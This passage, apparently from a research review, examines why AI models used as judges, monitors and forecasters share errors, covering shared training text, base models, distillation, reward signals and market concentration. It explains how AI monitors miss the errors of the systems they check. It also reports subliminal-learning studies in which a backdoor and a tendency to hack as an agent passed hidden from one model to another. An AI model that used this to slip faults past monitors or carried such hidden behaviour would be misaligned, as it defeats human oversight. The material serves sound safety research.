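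For the 12 errors in which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of ratings, 84 in all, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of 252 verdicts. A judge that is harsh in general would sometimes repeat it by accident. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's confident errors, against 47.9% expected.

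Essays by English learners were an exception, because the language models gave exactly the same wrong answer as Decider no more often than expected. But all 36 of their verdicts were wrong in the same direction as Decider's, and 20 were further from the human rating than Decider's were. Anyone who used a language model to check Decider on these essays would have seen some disagreement but never the right answer.

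The overlap limited the value of combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the decision model handled the cases it was sure of and passed the rest to one of these language models. The system often saved money, but its accuracy never exceeded that of the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an unclear standard. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The human raters also had instructions that the AI judges did not see. The designs may also differ less than they appear to, since Decider is a language model with further training. Models that differ more may share fewer errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared generative models with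 RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text and can't generate it. On two classification tasks, the generative models' errors overlapped about 2.2 times as much with each other as with RoBERTa's.

### Newer models

Many of the models in these studies are now out of date. Goel and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and Kohli's panel included GPT-4o. If overlap were a weakness of early models, it should have shrunk since then.

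Recent AI models seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses in 400 cases. Their accuracy was between 91% and 93%, and their mean error correlation was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller, freely downloadable models were only 66% accurate on average, but their error correlation was 0.20. In a more recent test, *FinGREAT* (2026), models classified 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about two or three.

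More capable models don't always share more mistakes. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a commonsense test of 12 models, the pairs with the most similar failures were all made up of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. This is only mild counter-evidence, because the published comparison is based on how often two models both failed, and models that fail more will also fail together more often.

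### Flawed answer keys and hard questions

A more serious objection is that the tests contain mistakes. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes this in MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models in the study were marked wrong on the same 160 questions, and some of their agreement came from flaws in the test.

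Errors in the answer key could also make better models look more alike, because when a model makes fewer real errors, a larger share of its recorded errors comes from the key. Suppose 3% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, and two judges each make real errors on 5% of cases, independently of each other. Both will appear 92% accurate, and their recorded errors will have a correlation of 0.33. If 5% of the key were wrong and the judges made real errors on only 3.2% of cases, they would still appear 92% accurate, but the correlation would be 0.57, about what Hossain and colleagues found for the leading models.

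They tested the effect of errors in the answer key by randomly reversing up to 10% of the correct answers, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrongly counted ones barely change the correlation. The figure of 0.56 may therefore be too high.

But flawed answer keys can't explain all the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) included a set of carefully checked statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". The error correlation for models' yes-or-no answers to these statements was 0.28, slightly above the average for all the paper's datasets. The coding agents' shared mistake about circles was also a real error, regardless of any answer key.

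Difficulty is another possible explanation. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, two AI models might share errors merely because some questions are hard for everyone. Several of the studies tried to rule this out:

- Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.
- Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. If difficulty for people explained the overlap, the correlation should have survived, but it fell from 0.391 to 0.06.
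- Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the smaller models found each case. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

These results make it unlikely that the models simply fail where people do. They don't rule out questions that are hard for advanced AI models in particular, but that is close to what a shared blind spot means. An error that a monitor misses does the same damage whatever its cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A human reviewer might catch the error if the case is hard only for AI, but replacing the monitor with a person won't help if the case is hard for everyone.

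### Fewer errors in total

Better models also make fewer mistakes, and this may matter more than how much those mistakes overlap. The chance that two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, as well as on their error correlation:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues used this formula to show why buying models from different families may help less than expected. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether claims were true from the internal signals of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

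The table applies the formula to the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, using each group's average error rate and correlation.

| | Five smaller judges | Three leading judges |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each judge | 34% | 8% |
| Error correlation | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Cases that two judges both get wrong | 16% | 4.8% |
| The same if errors were independent | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| Share of one judge's errors that another repeats | 47% | 60% |

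Two leading judges let through less than a third as many errors as two smaller ones, so the leading pair is the better choice despite its higher correlation. Diversity can even reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with the five smaller ones, the effective number of checks was 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

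The second opinion has nevertheless become less useful. A second judge would catch 53% of the first one's errors if both are smaller models, but only 40% if both are leading models. If people respond to better models by giving them more than about three times as many decisions, the total number of errors that pass both judges will rise. Those decisions may also be more important.

### From shared test errors to missed harm

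In most of these studies, two models answered the same question. A monitor instead judges another system's output, so its owner needs to know how often it accepts wrong output. Shared test errors are only indirect evidence of that rate.

Shared mistakes on a test would be good evidence of the danger of common-mode failure if monitors worked by answering the question themselves and comparing the results. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so it overrated almost every model less accurate than itself. But where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with factoring, a monitor may catch an error it would have made itself, and shared mistakes on a test then exaggerate the danger.

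In other cases the overlap may understate the danger, because a model that would answer correctly on its own might still accept a fluent argument for the wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues had their models judge fixed claims, and warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) finds that judges that share failures with a model also tend to endorse too many of its answers.

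Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested more directly how well models catch each other's mistakes. They gave 21 models problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with solutions from themselves and other models, and recorded how often each model accepted a wrong solution. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Checking across families also improved accuracy the most. Better models can therefore be better at checking models from other families, even though Goel and colleagues found that better models resemble each other more. The largest of the 21 models had 72 billion parameters, and a computer could confirm the answer to every problem, so the result may not extend to the most advanced systems or to questions of judgment.

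Even a complete record of wrong answers would not measure harm, because tests usually give every question equal weight. A monitor might miss a hundred trivial errors but catch the one that would have injured someone, or the other way around. A more direct test would start with harmful errors that people discovered without the monitor's help, for example through complaints or accidents, and count how many the monitor had flagged.

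Models that make similar choices can cause harm even when none of them gives a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm was randomly assigned a model, around 20% received none, because the models tended to reject the same people. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and each rejection might have been defensible on its own. A monitor that examined one firm at a time could approve every decision without detecting that the same people were being turned away everywhere.

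## What makes different AI models err alike?

If two AI models make the same mistakes because one company built both, a customer can replace one with a rival's model. The replacement will probably make the same mistakes, though, if they come from web pages that both original models learned from.

### Shared training text

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. A misconception common on the web can therefore end up in every company's models. Those models can also make the same wrong guess about a subject the web covers thinly, if it covers a similar subject in depth.

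Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, tested for shared errors by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. Each model answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about five of the 3,000 questions, but all four were wrong on 172.

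In 137 of these errors, all four models said that a script had a feature that it lacks according to the answer key, and in only 35 did they deny a feature that it has. For example, they all answered that consonants in Wancho, an Indian alphabet that dates from 2001, carry a built-in vowel. Most Indian scripts work that way, but Wancho does not. Fukui argues that the web has many descriptions of famous non-Western scripts and very few of obscure ones, so the models apply the familiar pattern to both. A monitor trained on the same text would rate the wrong answer as plausible.

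The answer key is the study's weak point. One question, whether a script is used for religion, accounts for 75 of the 172 shared errors, and some of the key's answers to it are debatable. The key's answer is "no" for Mongolian and Manchu, although people copied many Buddhist texts in both. Without that question, 97 shared errors remain, and the imbalance shrinks to 62 against 35. Some of those also look like mistakes in the key, which Fukui compiled with help from AI. For example, according to the key, neither Arabic nor hiragana uses diacritics, but Arabic marks short vowels with them and hiragana marks voiced consonants. The true number of shared errors is therefore probably well below 172, though it would have to be very far below to match the five expected if the models erred independently.

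Fukui also infers the cause without testing it. All four models learned from web text, but they may also have learned from one another's outputs or from similar human ratings.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, got closer to the cause by studying models that had not yet been trained to answer people. They gave three such models, from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, the opening of a helpful reply and had them complete a metaphor. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, Meta's model used a river in 87% of its answers, while the other two used a thief in 85% and 76%. Since the models had only been trained to predict text, that text is the most likely source of these patterns. But a stock metaphor isn't an error, and a comparison's frequency in the training text did not by itself predict which one a model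 would use most.

### A shared base model

Training a model on a large body of text is expensive, so developers usually do it once and then adapt the resulting base model into many specialised systems through much shorter training, called fine-tuning. A coding assistant and a code reviewer built from the same base model start with the same knowledge and gaps, and fine-tuning may leave many of those gaps in place.

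In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a less obvious effect of a shared base, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model with the same base on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data contained no mention of owls.

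Cloud and colleagues found a strong effect when teacher and student had the same base model, but did not find it between models that had started from different random settings. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation. Two copies of one base model have the same internal connections, so an adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes the two more alike in other ways. In a model with different connections, the adjustment that produces the same numbers need not be related to owls.

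So a company might remove every visible fault from an acting system's outputs, train a monitor on those outputs, and still pass on a hidden fault. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the result from preferences to behaviour. Its experiments passed on a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) and a tendency to hack when working as an agent. The effect depended heavily on the exact set-up.

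Later tests have given conflicting results on how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 13% without them.

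The effect can also occur when the whole model is retrained, so "artifact" was too strong a word. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found almost no effect from full retraining on about 26,000 examples. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest add-on. But with far more data, full retraining passed on the preference too. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full retraining in a small model.

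Tang and colleagues also showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and were trained on text in a different order, 19% of students passed that test, and their typical increase was 0.8 points, though one student's increase was 61 points.

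The difference mostly disappeared under another training method, in which the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. With this method, the preference passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. This is partly because the probabilities include those for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names, much less of the preference passed to the student.

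Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk of hidden transfer but does not eliminate it. Most of these experiments look at favourite animals in small models, so they show that flaws could spread this way but do not measure how many do.

### Training on other models' outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. It is cheap because a developer can pay for a good answer once and reuse it. It could also make models from rival companies inherit the same errors, because the training data doesn't show which of the original model's answers are wrong.

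AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into mainstream Chinese industry, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. If a firm uses a Qwen model to check a GPT model's work, the checker may therefore share some of the GPT model's errors. Distillation is common in other countries too.

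Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, directly measured how errors pass from teacher models to student models. They trained the teachers to end about a fifth of their lists one item too early, a mistake the students almost never made at first. After training on the teachers' answers, the students made it about as often as the teachers did.

They then tested a newer method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every word. In one widely used version, the students' error rate rose by less than 0.05 percentage points over the 42 training steps of the main test. This version adjusts each choice roughly in proportion to how often the student already makes it, so a mistake the student hardly ever makes gets almost no reinforcement.

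That delayed the error more than it prevented it. In a run five times as long, three of eight Qwen students picked it up. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.1% of their answers picked it up within the original 42 steps. If two models have learned the same misconception from the web, even faintly, this kind of distillation could strengthen it in the student. A routine test might not reveal the problem, because the Qwen students' most probable answers were still correct and the error appeared only when Li and colleagues sampled a range of answers.

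Distillation also removes errors, often more than it adds. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers models that classify the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Student models copied some of their teacher's mistakes but made fewer mistakes overall than the same models trained without a teacher. However, two students with different designs made almost the same predictions because both had learned from the same teacher. If AI monitors behave the same way, distilling two of them from one teacher could make each more accurate but leave little reason to run both.

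AI-written training data does not always make an existing weakness worse. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples written by a language model. The data did not reinforce the crude shortcuts that such models are known to take, although Zhang and Pavlick had expected it to. The variety of sources may also matter. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models less biased towards their own outputs, and that the improvement was smallest when all the data came from a single AI model.

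### Shared reward signals

Developers usually finish training a model by rewarding answers that people like. Human raters compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings so that it can score millions more. If raters at every company are impressed by a confident tone, for example, every company's models may learn to sound confident even when they are wrong. A judge model trained on similar ratings would then approve those confident wrong answers.

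Models from different companies give very similar answers even when there is no right one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while pairs of answers picked at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that it is a river.

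Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a large set. Reward models and judge models followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, because equally good answers differ little in the ratings to be predicted. But a reward model that scores two equally good answers differently will train other models to prefer one of them. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the similarity between models, and they mention shared data and AI-written training text as other possible explanations.

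Fortier and colleagues have since found evidence against reward signals as the main cause. They followed two families of models through each stage of training. After the first stage, in which a model only imitates example answers, each model's answers to a given request were already very similar. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, made them only a little more similar. Nearly the same requests drew the most uniform answers after the first stage and at the end of training.

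In the same study, adding a single training example that used a model's most common comparison for a topic raised that comparison's share of the model's answers to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. It took five to seven copies of an implausible example to change the model's answers. Later training seems to strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than it creates new ones.

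These results concern how repetitive each model is, mostly on creative tasks, so they don't rule out that different companies' models learn the same specific faults from similar ratings. That cause is plausible, but there is no good measurement of it yet.

### Market concentration

When many organisations buy from a few providers, the same model may build a product, check it for the seller and check it again for the buyer. Economists call dependence on one algorithm a monoculture, after the farming practice in which one disease can destroy a whole crop.

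The standard theory comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which is about hiring. Suppose an algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than any firm could on its own. Each firm then has good reason to use it. But if they all do, a strong applicant whom the algorithm underrates may be rejected everywhere, whereas separate methods would give that person several chances. Despite the algorithm's greater accuracy in each case, the firms can end up with worse hires overall, even without any sudden failure. The paper shows only that this can happen under certain conditions, not that monoculture is always harmful.

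The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose a software supplier and its customer both review the same AI-written code. Monitor A misses 8% of errors and monitor B misses 10%, so each firm, considering only its own results, chooses A. If both copies of A miss the same errors, 8% get past both firms. If one firm chose B instead, and the two monitors erred independently, only 0.8% would. With an error correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues found for leading judge models, about 5.4% would. Switching one firm to the slightly worse monitor would still help, but less than half as much as it would if the monitors erred independently.

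Two recent papers suggest that the danger in hiring may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose in this way and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms could all share a system that combines many algorithms. In its simulations, firms sharing such a system chose slightly better than firms that each used a different algorithm, and firms sharing a single algorithm chose worst.

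These results are less reassuring for monitoring. They concern the overall quality of hires, while people who run a monitor may care most about a few serious errors that nobody catches. The combined system also did well because it drew on many independent estimates, and a panel of AI models provides far fewer of those than it has models.

### What changing provider would remove

| Source of shared errors | Effect of changing provider |
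|---|---|
| Same model in both roles | Removes it |
| Same base model | Removes it only if the new product has a different base |
| Distillation | Little, if one model learned from the other or both had the same teacher |
| Reward signals | Uncertain, because companies may use similar raters and reward models |
| Training text | Little, because most companies draw on the same web |

Customers can't always tell which model a product is built on. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build prominent products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Two products with different American brands could therefore share the same Chinese base model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of several AI agents, recommends that risk assessments record where each model came from.

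The results from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how much switching to a model with a different company and architecture would help. On the larger of their two leaderboards, sharing both added about 14 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers. Even if every pair had shared both, subtracting those points would leave agreement at about 28%, more than twice the chance level. Most of the overlap therefore doesn't seem to come from a shared company or architecture. Some of the remainder may reflect wrong answers that would tempt anyone.

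Dividing the remainder among the other causes is much harder. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architecture as explanations for the errors that AI forecasters share, but doesn't separate them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to science questions with high confidence, which could reflect bias in their training text, common human misconceptions or flawed questions. Training text and distillation are also becoming difficult to tell apart. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a company that never deliberately distils a rival's model may still train on that model's outputs.

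Researchers could separate the causes by training otherwise identical models on different collections of text and comparing their errors. Suitable models already exist on a small scale. Tang and colleagues used models that differ in training text, random starting settings or both, but they measured how preferences spread between the models, not how often the models made the same mistakes.

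## Do AI forecasters miss the same events?

Suppose two people guess how many cars a factory will make next week. One guesses 80, the other guesses 120, and the factory makes 100. Each is wrong by 20, but their average is right because the errors cancel. If they guess 120 and 130 instead, both are too high, and their average is off by 25, which is worse than the first guess alone. Anyone who uses several AI forecasters to anticipate the effects of AI is relying on their errors to mostly cancel.

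Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relationship:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

For the first pair of guesses, this is 400 − 400 = 0. For the second, it is 650 − 25 = 625, which is 25 squared. Averaging therefore reduces error only to the extent that the forecasts differ, so a hundred forecasters who all give the same number are no better than one.

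### Accuracy in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so the bots' probabilities were typically about 18% lower than the professionals' in 2025 and 0.3% lower in 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

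ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to this fixed baseline, though the company has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. In Metaculus's summer cup, where people and bots competed against each other, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

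Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that of the 527 forecasters on the test by August, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably did better. The price is also a common source of error, because forecasters that start from it and adjust only slightly will all be wrong when the market is.

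### Three models and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested directly whether AI forecasters make the same errors. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. He gave each model the question and some background, but no web search. He calculated the error on each question as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

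The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 154 questions on which all three were almost certain and correct only raised the mean correlation to 0.78.

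The models were much less accurate than today's forecasting systems. Their Brier scores, which are average squared errors, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084. (Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.)

### The outcome every forecaster shares

The figure of 0.77 is less striking than it looks because two forecasters can't err in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question. If the event happens, both forecasts were too low, and if it doesn't, both were too high. Their errors therefore tend to be correlated even if the forecasters have nothing else in common.

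Suppose A and B each have a private source of information that is right 75% of the time. Each forecasts 75% when the source points to Yes and 25% when it points to No. Their sources err independently, and half of the events happen. In 32 typical questions, the forecasts would be:

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Events that happened | Events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 9 | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 3 |
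| 25% | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 9 |

Neither forecaster is biased, and B's source is no more likely to be wrong when A's is. Yet the correlation between their errors is 0.75, almost the same as Spiro's 0.77. Their Brier score is 0.1875, close to GPT-4o's 0.183. The example shows that forecasters of roughly this accuracy could have errors this strongly correlated without any shared bias. It can't show how much of Spiro's 0.77 comes from shared outcomes, because the real models were less well calibrated and the real questions were not evenly split.

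The correlation also depends on accuracy. If A's and B's sources were right 90% of the time, and A and B forecast 90% or 10%, the correlation would be only 0.36, so better forecasters could appear more independent just because they are more accurate. This is one reason not to compare 0.77 with the human range of 0.1 to 0.3. Another is that the human figures come from different data, which Mannes and colleagues published in 2014.

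Treating the correlation as a measure of redundancy would also undervalue B. When A and B both forecast 75%, 90% of the events happen, so someone who knew that A and B had independent sources should forecast 90%. A simple average stays at 75% and loses much of the information B adds.

A fairer test would hold the outcome fixed. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) defines overlap this way, as the relationship between two forecasters' errors given the true state of the world. For yes-or-no questions, that means correlating the forecasts among events that happened, and separately among those that did not. In the example both correlations are zero. For real forecasters they would probably be positive, because some events surprise almost everyone. Testing whether AI models' errors overlap more than people's would require the same correlations for individual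 people of similar accuracy, answering the same questions on the same dates with the same information. Spiro had the community's combined forecast, which can't show how far its members' errors overlap.

A less prominent result in the study is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. A bias that large across 568 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, and averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove it.

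### Numerical estimates

Estimating a quantity avoids part of the problem, because the answer already exists and an estimate can be too high or too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 questions that call for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected about 2.5 million answers and measured the errors in powers of ten.

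Each error had two parts, the model's average error on that question and a remainder that varied from one attempt to the next. Averaging repeated attempts can remove only the remainder, which was small. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. A team of 30 copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%. The error would have fallen by 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which would make 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

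These errors also depend on the true answer. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their estimates were pulled towards about a million. Two models that answered "a million" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever had caused the habit. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between different models' average errors fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Other ways of limiting the influence of extreme questions gave values as low as 0.60. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, and removing those questions made little difference. The remaining correlation is stronger evidence of shared mistakes than Spiro's, although misleading questions might account for some of it.

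Letting the models confer made their answers much more similar but only slightly more accurate. Five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error of their combined forecast ended up only 2.1% below that of a single copy, and most of that improvement came from averaging their initial answers. In a separate set of runs, copies that revised alone improved at least as much. Agreement among AI forecasters after a discussion therefore gives an owner little reason to trust their forecast more.

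These were small models by current standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their reasoning modes were turned off, and they could not look anything up. Leading forecasting systems search the news and reason at length, so the figure of 1.1 may not apply to them.

### Combining AI forecasters

Newer systems also gain more from being combined with a different kind of forecaster than with a similar one. Aitchison and colleagues, of the forecasting company Mantic, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They allowed five forecasts per question and scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing them among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

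Dropping Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made such similar forecasts that each could replace the other. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, so the exact gains may not carry over to new ones.

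A larger test gives more support for combining models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts from 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench, sorted into 16 overlapping comparisons. In 11 of the 16, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined using weights learned from separate questions, matched or beat the strongest forecaster. Each comparison had about 70 pairs on average, so a few of the best pairs may have been lucky. Adding more models did not consistently help.

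Metaculus saw a similar limit in its spring 2026 tournament. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear benefit from adding more than two. One possible reason is that the bots shared models. Of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey, all had used a recent version of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Larger teams did worse, mainly because they included weaker bots. By summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

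### Adding people

People might supply the variety that AI forecasters lack. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people differed more from one another. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which showing AI models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. That gain may come more from the quality of the human forecasts than from their independence.

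Byun and Wilder worked out when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast without knowing exactly how accurate it is. If the person knew how both forecasts related to the truth, any new information in the AI's forecast would help. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the human and AI errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the human forecast that is noise. If the errors have no positive covariance, any minimum level of AI skill is enough. Otherwise, better human forecasters can tolerate less overlap between their errors and the AI's. For someone whose forecasts are half noise, γ can be up to half of δ, but for an expert whose forecasts are one-tenth noise, it can be at most a tenth of δ.

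Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors were positively correlated on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the AI to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. People may still benefit from a good AI forecast, but they can't assume they will just because it comes from a machine.

Human and AI forecasts may also be growing more alike. Metaculus's published confidence intervals imply that the score between the human and AI teams varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18 in spring 2026. This means their probabilities for the actual outcome typically differed by a factor of about 1.5 in 2025 and about 1.2 in 2026. The questions changed between tournaments, and two teams will also agree more if both become more accurate. Peng and colleagues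 cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and colleagues, which also found that more accurate AI forecasts correlate more strongly with combined human forecasts. Whatever the reason, a mixed team has less disagreement left to exploit.

People who consult AI before forecasting would increase the overlap. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the AI forecasts, but also towards the truth. After adjusting for the movement towards the truth, the community had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the AI forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

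This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. If the true effect were 2.3%, a study of this size would have a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but based on the study's own margin of error, an 80% chance would require about 1,300. The second crowd forecast was also the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when people had had little time to adopt ChatGPT, so we can't infer much from the result about forecasters in 2026.

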